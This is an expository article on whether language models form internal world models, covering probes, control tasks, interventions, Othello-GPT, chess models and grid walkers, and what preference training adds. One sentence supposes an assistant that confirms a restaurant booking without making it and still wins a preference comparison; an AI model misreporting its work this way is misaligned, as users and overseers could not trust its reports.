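# Whether language models learn world models, and how far preference training supplies one

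## What is meant by a world model and by preference training

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to each possible continuation. Developers train it first on a very large amount of text and then, for most products, on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, which is called preference training. Researchers disagree about whether the network forms an internal representation of the things the text describes during training, usually called a world model. Another question is what preference training could add to a world model.

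Suppose a customer asks an automated assistant for a table for two on Friday at seven, and a few messages later writes "make it four, my parents are coming". The second message states very little of what the assistant has to work out. To act correctly, the assistant has to treat the earlier request as still open and change the number of guests while keeping the day and hour. It has to use the mention of the parents to read "four" as the number of guests rather than the hour, and replace two with four rather than add them to get six. If it has already reserved a small table, it also has to give that table up and find a larger one, which may not be free at seven.

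### The parts of a language model

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how the network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds information from other tokens to each vector. The vector for "four" starts out the same in every sentence, but a few layers later it may reflect that the four in a particular sentence is a count of guests. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. The network computes its probabilities for the next token from the last hidden state.

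Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine what each layer does to its input, and training adjusts them. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while it is in use, but it computes new hidden states for every text. Anything the network represents about this customer's Friday must therefore be in the hidden states, while the parameters hold whatever it has learned about restaurants in general.

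### Three senses of "world model"

In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) writes that the meaning of the term "remains surprisingly ambiguous". At least three uses matter here, and people who argue about world models often use different ones.

Researchers who study the inside of networks mostly mean a representation of the current state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give this sense a definition. Let $w$ be the real situation, $\alpha$ the process that turns it into text, $f_1$ the network up to some layer, and $g$ a simple function, typically a linear one, that reads something off the hidden states (a probe, in the usual vocabulary). The hidden states contain a world model if

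$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

where $\varphi(w)$ is a simplified description of the situation that a person can understand. For the booking, $\varphi(w)$ would be "Friday, seven, four guests". Real networks satisfy the equation only roughly. The definition also needs a guard against triviality, because the text itself may already display the answer. If customers restated their whole order in every message, a simple function of the latest message would recover everything, and the network would deserve no credit. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function of the raw input does the same job. They leave the effects of actions out on purpose.

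In reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act by trial and error, those effects are the main thing. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a large network to represent and predict the environment of a game, and then a much smaller controller that learned to act by means of it. In Zhu's notation such a transition model has the form

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

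meaning that the next state is a draw from a distribution that depends on the current state and on the action. With a transition model a system can try out an action without performing it. The assistant could work out, before touching the reservation, that giving up the small table at seven would leave the party with nothing.

Read literally, this formalism fits every language model. *From Tokens to States* (2026) defines the state as the text so far, the action as the next token, and the transition as appending that token to the text, a transition it calls trivial. An assistant that seats four people at a table for two still satisfies the definition, so satisfying it is no evidence that a model represents restaurants accurately.

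The remaining use of the term is looser. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses "world modelling" to mean "the ability to predict what comes next in *arbitrary* documents", so the "world" here is text. The paper measures this ability by perplexity, a score that gets worse as the model gives lower probabilities to the tokens that actually follow.

A system can have one of these without the others. An ordinary web form can correctly store the day, hour and number of guests without any model of what happens if the number goes up. A seating program may compute exactly which tables come free after a change, but if the chat software mistakenly passes on "two guests", the program will compute the consequences of the wrong request. A good text predictor may lack both abilities. Replies to "make it four" will mostly repeat the last number the customer mentioned, so a network that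 only copies the latest number will confidently predict "a table for four". If the customer then writes "oh no, my parents can't come after all", it will still predict four, although the number is back to two. Such messages are rare enough that the mistake would barely change the average prediction error over millions of documents. Zhu makes the general point that predicting plausible sequences does not imply accurate knowledge of what actions do, especially for unfamiliar actions or over many steps.

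A model can also represent the state correctly but predict text poorly. An assistant that always confirms in one fixed sentence may get every detail right and still be bad at guessing how a novelist or another waiter would have worded the confirmation. It seems better to call this guessing ability text prediction and to keep "world model" for a representation of a state, how it changes, or both.

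### Surface statistics or a model of the situation

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues make the best-known case against world models in language models. They were writing about the text-only models of the day, such as BERT and GPT-3. They argue that languages pair forms with meanings, but the training data contain only the forms. A network trained only on forms can learn which ones go together. In their view, when its output seems coherent, the coherence comes from the reader, because people automatically model whoever they suppose is speaking to them. They say the machine lacks "any model of the world, or any model of the reader's state of mind". They also cite experiments in which language models did well on tests of understanding until someone removed accidental cues from the test items.

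*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) starts from the same fact, that the network sees only text, and reaches the opposite conclusion. In its example, a chest contains only a key, so the chest is empty after the sentence "You pick up the key". The text doesn't state this, but a continuation in which you take an apple out of the chest no longer makes sense. Here, as in the booking example, which sentences can come next depends on the situation, so a network that keeps track of the situation can predict them better.

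Even if a world model would help a network predict text, the network may not learn one. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tested the related idea that predicting a text can lead a network to infer what its writer believes. The experiment used an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A believes one set of propositions, type B believes another, and type O believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, whose type is not stated. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network only to predict their text. The network was an LSTM, an older design than that of current chatbots, with hidden states of 512 numbers. A linear function of the hidden state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy on new articles. When Andreas set the initial hidden state to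 the average for type A, the network produced type-A propositions 89% of the time.

This toy world has only three kinds of people, but the example shows that a network can represent something its training data never labelled. Assuming that it can't is close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which is to conclude that a network does nothing but predict tokens because developers trained it to predict them. Bender and colleagues could reply that an author's type in the toy encyclopedia is only a pattern in the text, and therefore still form rather than meaning. It is hard to think of an experiment that would settle that part of the dispute, because it is about what should count as meaning.

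In the 2022 paper, Andreas claims only that real models sometimes infer partial and approximate representations of a writer's beliefs and aims. The paper opens with an example of failure, in which a version of GPT-3 continues the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died" by adding that she always made it for the speaker as a child. In a later lecture, *Language Models as World Models* (2024), Andreas suggests that inferring the underlying situation may be the only really reliable way to generate text. He also concedes that what experimenters find inside networks is probably closer to a running record of the latest information the text gives about each object, together with its implications. Such a record is enough to handle "make it four", but it can handle the parents' cancellation only if the implications include going back to two.

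Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, asks for more. Human understanding, on her account, rests on models that are compressed, that capture causes, and that a person can run forward to see what would happen. She contrasts them with shortcuts such as that of a network for classifying skin lesions, which had learned that a ruler in the photograph means cancer. To compare weaker and stronger models she borrows a scale from Andreas, with the solar system as its subject:

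- a lookup table, which answers only the questions someone stored in it;
- a map, from which one can read off many facts about a fixed arrangement;
- an orrery, the clockwork model with a crank, which also shows where the planets will be later;
- a full simulator, which can say what would happen if the Sun were heavier.

Andreas puts language models somewhere between the map and the orrery. Mitchell accepts that they have map-like structure, allows that tracking who does what in a story might count as orrery-like, and knows of little evidence for anything like a simulator. The two nearly agree on the facts and differ more over how much to require before using the term "world model". Mitchell concludes in the second part of her essay (2025) that there is not yet strong evidence for abstract world models in language models.

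To tell whether a system has a world model, one has to look at how it gets its answers, because good performance does not settle the question. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and few people would say that it has a model of the game.

### The stages of training

Training starts with next-token prediction on a collection of text and code, often trillions of words long. For each passage, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions. Given a customer's message about a restaurant, it might write the assistant's reply, but it might just as well write more messages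 from the customer or a review of the restaurant.

Next comes supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the base model to imitate the answers in example conversations that people have written or selected. The training is still next-token prediction, but on far less text, chosen much more carefully. The model learns the format of a conversation and its own role in it.

Preference training uses comparisons between replies instead of model answers. The language model produces two replies to the same message, and a person marks the better one. For example, one reply might say "Done, a table for four on Friday at seven" and the other "Done, a table for two on Friday at seven". Developers commonly use many of these judgements to train a second network, the reward model, which scores any reply. They then adjust the language model so that high-scoring replies become more probable. This is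 usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves. With either method, the person indicates only which reply they liked better, not what was wrong with the other one. A person who sees only the conversation also cannot tell whether the assistant changed the reservation.

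Training on verifiable rewards replaces that person with a program that checks whether a sum is right, whether a piece of code passes its tests or, in this case, whether the restaurant's system now holds a reservation for four. An assistant that politely confirms the reservation but books nothing can win a preference comparison, but it fails this check. Developers use such rewards heavily for models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The stages usually come in the order described here, though developers also repeat and mix them.

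### What preferences might do to a world model

The question of whether preference training "supplies" a world model contains three separate questions. One is whether preferences can create a world model where there was none. Mollo and Millière, whose argument Millière and Buckner report, hold that in one sense they can. Next-token prediction does not seem the right objective for giving internal states the function of representing the world. Training on human preferences, they argue, selects internal states for their part in producing answers that are factually accurate, among other things, and so can give them that function. But their argument concerns the function of an internal state, and the state itself may well have existed before preference training. The experimental question is whether the number of guests can be read from a network's hidden states only after preference training.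 Li, Nye and Andreas give some reason to doubt this. In their models, the information about the situation came mainly from general pretraining and much less from later training on text of the same kind as the test. But that later training involved no preferences, so their result is only suggestive.

Preference training might also change an existing world model. Li, Shi and colleagues found that RLHF versions of Llama 2 and OLMo, another open model, predict text worse than their base models, even on chat data, and that further training on the target texts did not close the gap. They describe this as a partial loss of world modelling, which it is in their sense of the term. But the result doesn't show that the models lost track of any situation, because a model that has settled on a few ways of confirming a booking will predict other people's wording badly whether or not it has the booking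 details right. Testing for that loss would require comparing the models' hidden states before and after RLHF.

The remaining possibility is that preference training depends on a world model and does little without one. Suppose a person prefers the reply with "four" to the reply with "two". A network that already keeps track of the number of guests could learn from this to state the current number. A network that does not might learn to repeat the last number it saw, or to favor larger numbers. All three rules fit the person's choice, and they give different answers only when the parents cancel.

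## How researchers look for a world model inside a network

Without waiting for a cancellation, researchers can test whether a network keeps track of the number of guests. They can try to read the number from its hidden states, and they can alter those states to see whether the reply changes to match.

### Fitting a probe

Researchers usually train a small classifier as the probe. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what a network's middle layers contribute.

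For the booking, the experimenter would write several hundred conversations, half ending with two guests and half with four. The network processes each one with its parameters fixed, and the experimenter records a hidden state $h$ from one layer and one token. The last token of the prompt is a common choice because, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains, its hidden state can draw on all the earlier text. The experimenter then fits the classifier

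$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh)$$

where $W$ has one row of weights for each possible answer. Multiplying a row by $h$ gives a score for that answer. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Fitting changes $W$ and leaves the network alone. The last step is to test the probe on conversations that played no part in the fitting.

Real hidden states contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the conversations about two guests gave the hidden states (5, 3) and (2, 0), and those about four guests gave (3, 5) and (0, 2). Neither number separates the groups by itself, but the first minus the second is always 2 for a party of two and −2 for a party of four. Fitting might therefore arrive at

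$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with the top row for "two" and the bottom row for "four". A new conversation gives $h = (3, 1)$. The scores are $3 - 1 = 2$ for "two" and $-3 + 1 = -2$ for "four", and since $e^{2} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$, the probe gives "two" a probability of $7.39/7.53$, or about 98%.

If an experimenter tried a probe on dozens of layers and reported only the best score, part of that score would be luck. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, guarded against this by splitting 600 trials into thirds. They fitted the probe on one third, chose the layer on another and reported accuracy on the last. The chosen layer varied between repeats for 10 of their 16 models.

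The researchers also had to decide what counts as chance. Each of their prompts contains eight nouns, each paired with an action word, then 64 random tokens and a question about which action belongs to one of the nouns. There are 25 possible actions, so a blind guess is right 4% of the time. But a probe that only detects which actions occur in the prompt would be right 12.5% of the time, so the baseline should be 12.5%.

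### Controls

If the hidden state only stored the whole conversation word for word, a large enough probe could still learn to work out the party size itself, and its accuracy would not be evidence that the network had done so. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn on its own. They trained probes on ELMo, an older network that produces vectors for the words of a sentence, to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random and used that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these random labels only by recognizing and memorizing individual words.

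A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A nonlinear probe with one extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The extra layer barely improved accuracy on the real labels, but it let the probe learn random labels almost as well. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, and considering it can change the conclusion drawn from a probe. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but those on the second had higher selectivity, possibly because individual words are easier to recognize in the first layer.

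Linear probes miss whatever the network stores in another form. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), only nonlinear probes could read the board well from Othello-GPT, a model trained on Othello moves. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), linear probes succeeded after the experimenters relabelled the squares from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours". A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a world model.

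Researchers can also shuffle the labels separately for each example, rather than for each word, to check for faults in the procedure. A probe can't predict such labels on new examples, so accuracy above chance would suggest a problem such as a leak between the training and test data. *To See or To Please* (2026) used such random labels with three models that process both images and text. Average accuracy was 48 to 49%, whereas the same kind of probe distinguished normal inputs from ones with the image blanked out at least 99% of the time.

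An untrained network is a more demanding comparison. Even with random parameters, different words start as different vectors, and some of that difference survives the later layers. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomly initialized BERT. A simple probe on its hidden states could still predict better than chance whether a sentence was positive.

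*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) shows how much it can matter to test a probe on an untrained copy of the network as well. The network generates molecules and has 2.9 million parameters. A probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained copy. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so training had clearly taught it something that the probe did not detect. This comparison is a practical form of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition for a "learned" world model, which is that the raw input should not give the answer away just as easily.

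A probe may also respond to the experimenter's wording. If every four-guest conversation mentions parents, a probe could be perfectly accurate just by detecting parents. Researchers can prevent this by writing the test conversations from different templates than the training ones. Ravulapalli and colleagues went further and kept the list of nouns and actions identical, changing only the noun in the question. A probe that detects only which actions are present, or which came last, would then be right one time in eight. Their probe's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than that on average, so it was detecting something about which action went with which noun.

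Comparing a model before and after further training also requires fitting a new probe at each stage. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. The accuracy of a probe fitted to the base model fell from 86% to 71%, but that of probes fitted anew at each stage fell only to 79%. Using only the original probe would have overstated how much the model had lost.

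### Readable and used

A property can pass all these controls and still have no effect on the network's answers. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander and colleagues trained some networks on tasks that required a grammatical property, such as tense, and others on tasks that did not. Probes detected the property about equally well in both cases.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied two-layer networks with at most about 138,000 parameters that had learned to close nested brackets in the right order, as in "([{}])". A probe could read the nesting depth fairly well (a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions), but deleting the directions it had found did not reduce the networks' accuracy. When Sharma and colleagues instead stopped the second layer from taking information from the matching opening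 bracket, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 97 percentage points. Blocking a random connection lowered it by about one point. Further tests suggested, however, that the directions the probe found do help the networks find the right bracket.

The choice of layer also matters, because the best layer for a probe can be the wrong one for an intervention. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined how a model represents the expertise of the person it is talking to. A probe read this representation best at layer 8, but altering it there had no effect on the output. The same alteration began to work only around layer 36. The experiment covers one model and 28 synthetic conversations, so the particular layers may not carry over to other models.

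### Changing the state

An intervention replaces the network's representation of the actual situation with that of another and checks whether the output suits the new one. Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, did this with transformers that they had trained to solve Rubik's Cubes. They fitted a linear probe for the colour of each square. Take a cube in state $S$ and a different target state $T$. Let $v_i$ be the probe's row for the colour of square $i$ in $S$, and $\tilde v_i$ its row for the colour of that square in $T$. The altered hidden state is

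$$h' = \Big(I - \sum_i \frac{v_i v_i^\top}{\lVert v_i\rVert^2}\Big)h + \sum_i \alpha_i \tilde v_i$$

where $I$ leaves a vector as it is. The part in brackets subtracts from $h$ whatever points along the directions for the actual colours, and the last sum adds the directions for the new ones. Gupta and colleagues increased each $\alpha_i$ until the probe read the new colour by a fixed margin, and then rescaled $h'$ to the original length of $h$.

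In the booking example, $h = (3, 1)$ and the direction for "two" is $v = (1, -1)$. Their dot product is 2, and the squared length of $v$ is also 2. The first step therefore subtracts $(2/2)\,v = (1, -1)$ from $h$, leaving (2, 2). Both of the probe's scores are now zero, so it gives each answer 50%. Adding the direction for "four", (−1, 1), with $\alpha = 1$ gives (1, 3), and the probe now gives "four" a probability of 98%. This vector has the same length as $h$, so it doesn't need rescaling. The edit also preserves the component (2, 2), which might carry the day and hour.

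The construction guarantees that the probe now reads "four", so the test is how the rest of the network responds to (1, 3). Gupta and colleagues chose pairs of cube states that share no good next move, and counted an intervention as successful if the network's top move was good for $T$. A success shows that later layers respond to the altered state much as they would to the real one.

Such an intervention gives stronger evidence when the output follows from the state than when it only names the state. An experimenter who alters the network close enough to its output can force almost any word. Ravulapalli and colleagues did this deliberately to check their code, and "repaired" at least 99% of the wrong answers. So if an assistant only says "a table for four" after the intervention, the experimenter may have done little more than force those words. It would be more convincing if the assistant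 also gave up the small table and looked for a larger one. Experimenters can also make a random change of the same size as a control. In the noun-and-action task, random changes fixed between 2% and 18% of errors, depending on the model.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret. The network may not use the property, may use it at a different layer, or may have a second copy of it. On the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, Ravulapalli and colleagues repaired only 18% of errors even when they steered towards the known correct answer, so a better probe could not have helped much.

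*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses a two-number example to explain why deletion is unreliable. Suppose a network stores the same fact $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that number leaves $(0, y)$. If later layers read the first number, the network's accuracy collapses even though the fact is still there. If they read the second, accuracy doesn't change even though the network depends on the fact. Fitting a new probe after the deletion can reveal the remaining copy. In every case Jiang checked, the new probe was about as accurate as the old one.

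Jiang then repeatedly fitted a linear probe and deleted what it read, until no linear probe could beat chance. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), by Elazar and colleagues, had paired this method with behavioural tests. In two pretrained models of at most 410 million parameters, Jiang's deletions removed 71% and 89% of the task accuracy, while random deletions of the same size removed under 3%. The models therefore relied on the deleted representations for most of their accuracy, although a single deletion had made those representations look unused. Likewise, deleting bracket depth without reducing accuracy is evidence that a model does not use depth only if a new probe can no longer read it.

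### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

In the noun-and-action task, probes often found the right action on trials where the model gave the wrong one. Averaged over 14 models, their accuracy on those trials was about 20 percentage points above one in eight. This does not establish that the model had the answer in its hidden state and lost it in the final step, from hidden state to output scores, as a counterexample from Ravulapalli and Chadha shows.

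Let the right answer $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the final hidden state equal $Z$, and let the network compute the output scores

$$S = (0,\; Z - 2)$$

for the answers 0 and 1. When $Z$ is 0 the scores are (0, −2), and when $Z$ is 1 they are (0, −1). The first score is higher both times, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe on the hidden state is right on every one of those errors. But anyone who looks at the second score can also tell exactly what $Z$ is, since −2 means 0 and −1 means 1. The output scores have lost nothing. The information disappears only when the model picks the higher score, and adding 1.5 to the second score would correct every error.

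In terms of uncertainty, write $H(Z \mid X)$ for how uncertain $Z$ remains once one knows $X$. With $R$ for the final hidden state and $\hat Z$ for the model's answer,

$$H(Z \mid R) \le H(Z \mid S) \le H(Z \mid \hat Z)$$

because the network computes each from the one before. In the example the three values are 0, 0 and 1 bit. Comparing a probe with the model's answer mixes the two steps together. To find out whether the output stage loses information, one has to train one decoder on $R$ and another on $S$ and compare them on the same trials.

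Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this with Pythia-1.4B, an open base model with 1.4 billion parameters, and used separate prompt templates for training and testing. On 193 errors by the fully trained model, they found no detectable advantage for the decoder that saw the hidden state. The test was small, with 20 training examples per possible answer and a single test template, so it can't rule out that some information is lost at the output stage. But it does show that a correct probe isn't enough to conclude that the output stage discarded the answer. It also means later training could fix many wrong answers by shifting the output scores, without improving the state representation.

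### What a confirmed world model would amount to

When a probe for a property passes its controls and an intervention produces output that fits the new state, the network can fairly be said to represent that property at that layer, for that kind of text, and its later layers can be said to be able to use it. It is less certain that they normally use it by the same route, because an artificial change may work through a pathway that is otherwise inactive. This evidence also does not establish that the network has a transition model. A more direct check is whether the network treats different histories alike when they lead to the same state.

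Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that even a confirmed world model, with states and transitions, would not amount to understanding. Their main example is Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes, which tests whether a number is prime. When it is set up to test 641, one particular domino never falls. Someone with a perfect model of the dominoes could explain this by pointing out that none of its neighbours fell either, and so on back to the start, but the explanation that matters is that 641 is prime. Similarly, a person can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order, or picture electrons jumping between Bohr's orbits without knowing that he proposed them to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

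One could count "641 is prime" as a state too, but Gupta and Pruthi answer that if anything can be a state, no failure of understanding could count against the theory. A reviewer for the AAAI conference, which accepted the paper as a poster, called this circular, saying that they define world models narrowly and then find them too narrow. The reviewer has a point, because the claim that a particular network represents primality can be tested. Researchers could probe for that representation on new numbers, then alter it and see whether the network's prediction for that domino changes. But part of Gupta and Pruthi's objection still stands, because a positive result wouldn't show whether the network grasped why primality matters to the dominoes.

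Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three kinds of understanding: having concepts, keeping track of facts about the world, and grasping a principle that connects those facts. They argue that language models show signs of all three, in forms very unlike the human ones. By their account, a network that only tracked the dominoes would have the second kind but not the third.

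## What small models learn from game moves and routes

Board games suit this kind of experiment because a short program can compute the exact position after any list of moves, while the network is given only the list. Li, Hopkins and colleagues used Othello in *Emergent World Representations*, and most later work on games and routes either extends their experiment or disputes what it showed.

### Othello-GPT

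Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The record of a move is just the new disc's square, such as E3. Li, Hopkins and colleagues gave each of the 60 playable squares its own token, so a whole game is a text of at most 60 tokens. The text includes no explicit information about the board, colours or captures, or about which squares are adjacent, such as B4 and C4.

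"Emergent World Representations" describes a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. It had 8 layers and hidden states of 512 numbers. One version learned from 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the synthetic version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the championship version's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorized games can't explain this, because a copy trained without any game that opens with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves, still made an illegal top prediction only 0.02% of the time.

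A nonlinear probe trained to predict the content of each square was wrong on 1.7% of squares at the best layer of the synthetic version and 9.4% for the championship version. On an untrained network, it was wrong on at least 25%.

The experimenters then changed one square at a time in the synthetic version's representation of the board. They adjusted the hidden state in small steps until the probe decoded the new board. They repeated this at five successive layers, because later layers also draw on the unaltered hidden states of earlier moves and can undo a change made at only one layer. If the new board had $N$ legal moves, they compared these with the network's $N$ most probable moves and counted every move it wrongly included or left out. The network averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On another 1,000 boards, which no legal game can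 produce, it averaged 0.06 instead of 2.59. The results on the impossible boards are stronger evidence, because the network could not have memorized continuations for them from real games.

Linear probes for black and white had failed, and Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found out why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The network mainly records whether a disc belongs to the current player or to the opponent. Let $s$ be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $p$ be +1 on odd-numbered moves, which are normally Black's, and −1 on even ones. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black, is then

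$$c = s \cdot p$$

A probe has to multiply two numbers to recover the colour, which a linear function can't do. The accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to 99.6% at the best layer when they classified by "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead.

This code suits the game because both players follow the same rule. A network that stores ownership can use one procedure to find legal moves for either side, without handling Black and White separately as it would have to if it stored colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also found that some attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens, take it only from every other move, and so from one player's moves. The right directions also made interventions simple. Adding one probe direction at each layer changed a disc's owner with an average of 0.10 errors and "erased" a disc with 0.02, compared with about 2.7 in both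 cases without intervention.

Yuan and Søgaard later repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), they report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples. They also report that these features were very similar across models, so the result does not depend on one particular network.

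### Why predicting moves rewards tracking the board

The start of a game shows how training rewards the network for tracking the colours of the discs, though nobody asked it to. In the experimenters' version of the board, white discs start on D5 and E4 and black discs on D4 and E5. Black plays E3, which traps the white disc on E4 and turns it black. White now has three legal replies, D3, F3 and F5. F3 is legal only because E4 has changed colour, but the text so far is just the token E3.

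A network that recorded where discs had been placed but missed the capture would wrongly reject F3 and accept the illegal moves C4, E2 and E6. Each such mistake lowers its accuracy in training. It could avoid these mistakes by memorizing what follows E3, but the number of possible games grows too quickly for memorization to work for long. The current board and whose turn it is determine the legal moves, so a network that computes the board can use the same procedure after any sequence of moves.

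But training rewards an internal representation of the board only as far as it improves the next prediction. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg compared the first layer at which a probe could read the entire board correctly with the first layer at which the network's own move predictions were correct. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the move predictions were often correct at an earlier layer than the board. By then few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. Probes also became less accurate late in the game, but interventions on the board representation still worked (0.11 errors against 1.99). This suggests that the network has several ways of finding legal moves and uses the board in at least one of them.

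### Chess, and who is playing it

Li, Hopkins and colleagues got their clearest results from random games, and Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg's methods worked poorly on the model trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human dataset had been too small. He trained two models, with 25 and 50 million parameters, to predict the next character of ordinary chess notation, using 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

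Karvonen's chess models made legal moves more than 99.5% of the time. The larger model won 64% of its games, counting draws as half a win, against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish, rated about 1300. A linear probe identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% on an untrained network of the same shape. Karvonen then found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the hidden states. This raised the share of the larger model's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from about 41% to 92%. Most of the unedited model's illegal moves were moves of the missing piece. However, the edit was imprecise and lowered the probe's confidence about other pieces.

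Human games also carry information about the players. A probe classified White as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with about 90% accuracy on the larger model, against 69% on an untrained one. To test whether the model uses this information, Karvonen took the difference between its average hidden states in 2,000 games by strong players and in 2,000 by weak ones. Subtracting that difference from the larger model's hidden states lowered its score against Stockfish from 70% to 12%. Adding it helped little in ordinary games, but after 20 random opening moves it raised the score from 17% to 43%.

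This is probably because 20 random moves look like very bad play. Karvonen's probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The model had learned to predict what the players would do, and it predicted that bad players would keep playing badly. Like the LSTM in Andreas's artificial encyclopedia, it had inferred something about the text's author that wasn't labeled in its training data. The relevant state for a text predictor therefore includes the players as well as the board.

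### Which parts of the world the predictions need

It is hard to say exactly what an ideal predictor of Othello or chess moves would have to remember. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) uses a task where this can be calculated. A walker starts at the centre of a grid and takes 20 steps left, right, up or down, choosing at random among all the paths that bring it back to the start. The network receives up to 8 steps and predicts the next.

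The best prediction depends on the walker's position and on how many steps remain, and not on the order of the earlier steps. With $u = x + y$ and $v = x - y$, each step changes both numbers by +1 or −1. If $\tau$ steps remain, the probability of a step $(\Delta u, \Delta v)$ is

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1 - \frac{u}{\tau}\,\Delta u\right)\left(1 - \frac{v}{\tau}\,\Delta v\right)$$

Suppose the walker is two squares to the right of the start after 8 steps. Then $u = v = 2$ and $\tau = 12$. A step to the left lowers both $u$ and $v$, so its probability is $\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{7}{6}\right)^2$, or about 34%. The probability of a step to the right is $\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{5}{6}\right)^2$, or about 17%. If the walker had reached the same square after only 2 steps, with 18 remaining, these probabilities would be 31% and 20%, because it would have more steps in which to return.

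The experimenters trained transformers with one or two layers on this walker, on one with two possible endpoints, and on one that must avoid obstacles. All the models made predictions about as good as the calculation allows. Their hidden states differed from one stage to the next. After the first attention step, three quantities accounted for 86 to 99% of the variation: the average horizontal displacement $x/t$, the average vertical displacement $y/t$, and the logarithm of the number of steps, $\log t$. The attention step gets the two displacements by averaging a vector for each direction over all the steps so far, so a step to the left cancels one to the right. This average keeps the position needed for prediction and discards the order of the steps, which is irrelevant.

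At that stage the three kinds of network had very similar hidden states. The similarity fell sharply in the later part of each network, which turned the position into next-step probabilities. So in the early stage the geometry comes from what matters for the walker's whole future, and in the late stage from what matters for the next step.

The obstacles leave three different squares with exactly the same next-step probabilities, although the walks that continue from them differ later on. The transformers still represented the three squares differently. Next-step prediction did not require this, and it probably happened because averaging the steps is easy for attention and also preserves position. Recurrent networks, which read the steps one after another, predicted equally well. Probes could recover the position from them too, but these networks mixed it with other information instead of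 storing it separately. The task determines what a network must be able to distinguish, while the architecture influences how the network stores this and what else it keeps. These networks are tiny, though, and the experimenters did not test them on longer walks or altered grids.

### Two routes to the same corner

A network can predict nearly every next step correctly and still have a poor model of the game or map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. A program that ignores the game and picks a column at random always makes a valid move until a column fills up. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, its move is valid in more than 99% of positions.

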